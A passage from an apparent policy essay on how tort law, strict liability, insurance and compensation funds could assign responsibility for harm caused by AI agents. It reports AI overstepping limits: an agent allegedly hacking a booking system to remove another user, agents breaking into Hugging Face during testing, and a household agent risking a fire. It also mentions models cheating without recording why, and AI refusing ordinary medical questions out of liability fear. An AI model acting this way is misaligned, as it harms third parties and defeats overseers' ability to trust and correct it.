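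Rane applies the rule to the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The car's system did not cope with people who cross away from a crosswalk. Rane adds that the fault might have been narrower if the system had learned about jaywalkers in general but had never encountered a red-headed one. No engineer would think to test for hair colour, but a large enough sample of real street scenes might still reveal the problem. The requirement of representative testing is the best part of the proposal because it does not depend on anyone having imagined the danger.

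Rane also suggests that a company that publishes its test results may bear less of the responsibility, because publishing makes the danger more foreseeable to others. That is reasonable when a hospital is buying a scheduling agent, but much less so for the resident, who will not read a long technical report.

The rule could be hard on small companies and on volunteers who publish free models. OpenAI can replay 1.3 million conversations before a release, but a firm with three employees cannot, so the rule might give large developers a protection that their smaller rivals can't afford. Rane would allow regulators to offer safe harbours in low-risk cases, and outsiders can test an open model themselves. These answers are adequate for an app that suggests recipes, but a company that can't afford to test whether its agent could start a fire should probably not connect it to a stove.

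### Asking why the system failed

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, notes that AI systems make unusual errors, while tort law's categories assume foreseeable ones. It proposes basing liability on why the system failed. Developers would therefore have to prioritize provenance, meaning records of where each part of a system came from and who changed it.

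In the stove case, the records might show that the developer had fine-tuned the agent on careless examples, much as Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code. The developer would then be the natural party to pay, even if no expert had connected those examples with stoves. If the records showed that the deployer had removed a permission check, the deployer would be the natural one to pay. The resident might bear part of the loss if they had told the agent to have breakfast hot by six, whatever it took.

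Cases are difficult to decide when nobody can find out why the system failed. There may be many of them, because engineers cannot determine the reason from a model's weights. If the injured resident loses such cases, the developer with the worst records benefits most. Ruling against the developer instead amounts to strict liability for unexplained failures, but it is the better rule, and the California case about the hotel pool is a precedent for it.

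Records can hurt the company that keeps them, since claimants' lawyers will ask to see them. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of tort claims discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies mainly on developers to find them. Rane gives the example of *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The defence long maintained that it did not have the data showing the cause, until a forensic expert hired by the claimants recovered it. The jury awarded $329 million.

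A legislature could make a missing record worse for a developer in court than a damaging one, for example by requiring developers to keep logs and letting juries assume that any missing logs would have hurt the developer's case. This works for logs but less well for tests, because a judge can see a gap in a log but may never learn of an experiment that the company decided not to run.

### Using the system's own predictions as evidence

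In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang propose keeping the ordinary rule that people are liable for harm their carelessness causes, but changing what counts as evidence of carelessness. A court would use the AI system's goals, predictions and safeguards as proxies for intent, foresight and reasonable care. After an accident, it would draw a graph of how the developers, fine-tuners, deployers, users and AI systems had influenced one another, and divide the fault among the humans.

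Suppose the household agent's log contains an estimated 3% risk of fire from switching on the stove. The agent went ahead because nobody had instructed it to stop at that level of risk. Although no engineer foresaw the fire, a jury could fairly find the developer careless for building a system that could predict a fire but had no rule for when a predicted risk should make it stop.

The developer would reply, correctly, that the agent made its estimate after the engineers had gone home, so the log does not show what they knew. But they could have known that the agent made such estimates. A more serious weakness is that a log without an estimate proves little. Models sometimes cheat without writing down why, so an agent may also take a danger into account without recording it. Under this rule, developers might also prefer agents that write less down.

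The developer can also point out that the user chose the task. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user asked for a place when none was available, and the developer supplied an agent that could and would break in to get one. Yao argues that describing such failures in general terms may establish that somebody owed a duty, but does not settle how to divide the fault among several people.

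The graph can show that the user's request and the developer's missing safeguard both contributed, but it provides no formula for calculating each one's share of responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang mention an older solution from Roman law. A master who ordered a slave to make a deal owed the whole debt, but if the slave had only been trading with a fund that the master had set aside, creditors could recover no more than the fund was worth. A similar rule for agents would make a user pay in full for a break-in he had asked for, but limit what he owed if he had given an ordinary instruction and the agent had chosen the crime. The deployer or developer would then owe the rest.

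### Strict liability for developers

All these rules let the developer argue that it was careful. Under strict liability, the resident would have to prove only the injury and its cause. Porcaro (2026) argued for strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, a week after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in. By October, Kahn (2026) was reporting in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the idea was winning support.

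Judges are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI by themselves. Calo told Axios that they probably won't impose it on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous abilities will probably spread to many more developers, which would bring AI development within the exception to strict liability for activities in common use. A legislature can avoid this problem by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous.

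The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that would do so. The institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published it in July for state legislatures to adopt. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model able to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe means at least one of the following:

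- 100 deaths;
- 500 serious injuries;
- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The developer cannot argue in its defense that the model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim can recover the whole loss from any of them, and the developers can then dispute their shares among themselves. The bill exempts deployers, users and universities, though other laws may still apply to them. Developers cannot use contracts to pass the cost on to customers.

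For the resident, the thresholds are the most important part of the bill. A single kitchen fire falls far below them. But the count of deaths and injuries can include everything a developer's models do in twelve months, and property damage is also totaled over a year, so the fire could qualify if it were one of thousands. None of the break-ins that companies reported in 2026 seems to come close to the thresholds.

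The bill also keeps foreseeability as a limit on liability. A developer that publishes its model's weights is liable for five years, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes. Lawyers would argue about how specifically to describe the catastrophe, as they do with harms in negligence cases. The bill also excludes developers whose contributions were too remote to be a proximate cause, which American courts often decide by asking whether the harm was foreseeable.

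Ramakrishnan offers the most developed case against strict liability. A model might teach programming well to a student who then uses the skill to steal, and it would be odd to make the developer pay for that. A university might fine-tune a sound model badly and misdiagnose a patient with it. Even a developer that controls the product will restrict useful answers if it must pay whenever one goes wrong. People who ask about a safe dose of medicine will then get a refusal, and nobody will sue over the harm refusals cause.

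Weil and the legal economist Steven Shavell reply that governments should subsidise the benefits and charge developers for the harms. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would make the company richer without giving it any reason to answer the question about the dose. That seems right for everyday questions, but it is less persuasive for a model that can shut down a power grid, where most people would accept some excess caution.

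Ramakrishnan prefers an addition to negligence law, borrowed from product liability. If a model clearly malfunctions, or does something that would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a person did it, the claimant could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Judges could go further and make the developer prove that it had been careful. This would help the resident more than Abungu's reform would, because that reform deals only with duty. But a developer that had been careful would still win, and the resident would bear the loss.

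Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, would apply strict liability to AI now and negligence later. In Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior compares AI to early cars, which were on the road before anyone had invented their safety equipment. Negligence becomes workable once an industry has its equivalents of the seat belt and the airbag, because courts can then compare the defendant's precautions with that equipment.

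### What a developer gains by looking for unknown dangers

Supporters of strict liability say that it gives developers a reason to search for dangers nobody has thought of. An invented example shows when this is true. A company is about to release a household agent that has a 10% chance of having a dangerous, unsuspected habit that would cause $40 million of injuries. The company can pay a team $1 million to search for unknown dangers. If the habit exists, the team has a 60% chance of finding it, and fixing it would cost $2 million.

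The search has a 6% chance (10% × 60%) of preventing $40 million of injuries for a $2 million repair. It is therefore worth an average of $2.28 million (0.06 × $38 million), so a company that cared equally about its own money and its customers' injuries would pay for it. The table shows the average cost to a company that cares only about its own money.

| Rule | Without the search | With the search |
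|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $4.00 million | $2.72 million |
| Negligence, if courts always excuse undiscovered dangers | nothing | $1.12 million |
| Negligence, if courts always call it careless not to search | $4.00 million | $1.12 million |

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm the habit causes, whether or not it could have known about the habit. Searching costs the company $1 million, plus an average of $0.12 million for repairs and $1.6 million for harm from habits the team misses. That total is $1.28 million less than the company would expect to pay without searching, and society gains the same amount.

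If courts excuse undiscovered dangers, the company will not search, because searching saves it nothing and could oblige it to pay for a repair. Real courts fall between the two negligence rows, since they sometimes expect defendants to investigate. With these figures, the company will search if it thinks a court is more than 28% likely to blame it for not searching ($1.12 million divided by $4 million).

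Rane's presumptions would push courts towards the last row, where searching saves the company $2.88 million, more than it does under strict liability. The company would even pay up to $3.88 million for a search worth $2.28 million. But the victims of a habit that the team missed, who lose $1.6 million on average, would probably get nothing.

Negligence works less well than the figures suggest, especially for dangers that are hard to find. Claimants normally have to show that a search would probably have prevented the injury. If the team had only a 40% chance of finding the habit, the claimants would lose, and the company could skip the search without risking liability.

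Strict liability has a different weakness, because a company can't pay more than it has. If this one had only $15 million, it would expect to pay $1.5 million without the search and $1.72 million with it, so it would not search. Strict liability also doesn't encourage a company to publish what it finds, because victims still have to prove that the agent caused the harm, and a published finding would help them.

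### Catastrophes and insurance

Even the largest company cannot pay for the harm it causes if the loss is large enough. Weil therefore proposes that courts make developers pay punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster. These damages would reflect the larger loss, which nobody could have collected if the disaster had happened.

For example, suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the developer is worth $200 billion. Victims could not collect $9.8 trillion of their losses, so the expected uncollectable loss is $980 million. Suppose the release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident of the same general kind. To make the developer account for the full risk before release, a court would have to award about $98 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened.

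The proposal works in theory because the developer could pay that sum, but an American court would find it very hard to award. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be 9,800 times the compensation. Weil can reply that a 1993 decision compared the award with the harm that might have happened as well as the harm that did. But nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, and the award would be off by the same factor as the estimate. Juries also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, whereas Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness.

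Compulsory insurance is a more ordinary solution. In the household example, an insurer that covered the whole risk would have to charge at least $4 million without the search and at least $1.6 million with it, so the search would again be worthwhile for the company with $15 million. This works only if the insurer can tell a good search from a bad one.

According to Douglas, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude it. For example, a doctor's malpractice policy may cover a mistake made with an AI tool, although the insurer never priced that risk. In a 2026 survey, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered AI-related losses. Lior expects insurers to act only after a large loss.

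Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can insure against every way people might misuse a general-purpose model, and notes that California's Supreme Court had a similar doubt about makers of component parts. The best reply is the American system for insuring nuclear power. Reactor operators buy private insurance up to a limit, share larger losses among themselves up to a cap, and leave Congress to deal with anything beyond it. This compensates people without anyone having to predict the accident. But it also limits what operators pay, which weakens their reason to prevent the worst accidents, and it depends on close regulation of every plant. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) treats the insurance available as one factor in how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

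### Enterprise liability and compensation funds

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang mainly propose holding whoever runs the process responsible. Applied to businesses, their proposal comes close to Judge Friendly's reasoning about the drunken sailor. The resident would sue the company that ran the household agent as a service, and would have to prove only that the fire was an accident characteristic of that business. The company could argue that it was not characteristic, for instance because lightning had struck the stove.

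A no-fault fund goes further by removing the defendant. The resident would file a claim showing the burns and the agent's part in causing them, and a fund financed by the industry would pay compensation. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposed a fund partly to help developers. When companies can't tell what courts will treat as foreseeable, they can't estimate what a lawsuit might cost, which discourages them from developing or adopting new systems. The United States has had a fund for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a small tax on each dose. Congress created it because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market.

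A fund is probably the fairest of these rules for harm that nobody could have foreseen, because such harm is close to pure bad luck and a fund spreads the cost over everyone who profits from the technology. But a fund does little to make developers careful. If the company in the household example pays a flat levy of $4 million, the search adds $1.12 million to its costs without reducing the levy.

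The usual reply is to vary the levy with each company's precautions and let the fund sue those that were careless. If the levy fell to $1.6 million for companies that searched, their incentive to search would be the same as under strict liability. The fund's managers would then have to judge how well each company had searched, as insurers must, but with less competitive pressure to judge well.

Ramakrishnan also asks why a public scheme should cover only injuries that AI causes. Someone whose kitchen burned down because of a faulty toaster needs the money just as much as someone harmed by AI. New Zealand avoids this problem by compensating almost all accidental injuries from public funds, whatever their cause, and in return it bars most lawsuits over them. Other countries would have to change much more than their AI law to copy this scheme.

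### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have kept the requirement of fault, so a person injured even though everyone had been careful would still have received nothing. It would mainly have helped claimants prove their cases, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output.

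On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back the directive. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported it but met "a big reluctance" among national governments. He said the AI Act and the revised product liability rules already cover some of the same issues.

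Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, were split. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, accused Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet because they want more regulation while European developers fall behind. But Axel Voss, a German conservative also from the centre-right, wants mandatory testing, incident reports and liability requirements as part of an international inspection system.

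Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and make the manufacturer pay. The new product directive will treat AI systems on sale in much the same way as chargers, which weakens the comparison as an argument for a new law on those products. But van Sparrentak also wants rules for testing and development, where the law does have a gap. Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company and the agents that broke in were still being tested.

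Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, says regulators can fine a company under it without any of the money reaching the victims. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, considers the Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. Any new directive would need the agreement of the national governments that resisted the previous one.

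### Altman's suggestion and the American bills

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc, citing Politico, compares it to what the Socialists and Greens want. The framework would apply based on what a model can do, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular attack was foreseeable. Someone other than the developer would have to test for that ability, because otherwise a company could avoid the framework by not testing.

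OpenAI has described security duties in more detail than compensation. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. That division of duties is sensible, and a court could use it as a standard of care.

A few months before the break-in, OpenAI had supported a bill in the opposite direction, Illinois's SB 3444, which would limit liability for catastrophic AI harm (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*). Anthropic backed a competing bill, Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Both bills were still before the state's General Assembly in mid-April.

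As of August 2026, no federal statute defined who is responsible for an AI disaster, and proposals in Congress differed on whether to expand or limit developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that professionals make with AI, if the developers publish certain information about their models. Neither bill seems to have passed. In August 2026, Axios still described a law on non-consensual intimate images as the main federal statute specific to AI.

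The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, could help claimants, although it does not address compensation. Rep. Lieu's office explains that companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights. A rule based on the reason for a failure would require records like these. Kahn reports that in October the White House ordered leading developers to disclose any incidents they knew of and help the affected organisations repair the damage. This help is a partial remedy, but an organisation would still have to go to court to recover losses beyond the repairs.

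*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, points out that legal protections for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies even from claims over risks they should have anticipated. It would have the government define hazard levels and place independent examiners inside the companies. An essay in Tech Policy Press proposes a new corporate crime for preventable harm caused by autonomous systems.

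Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
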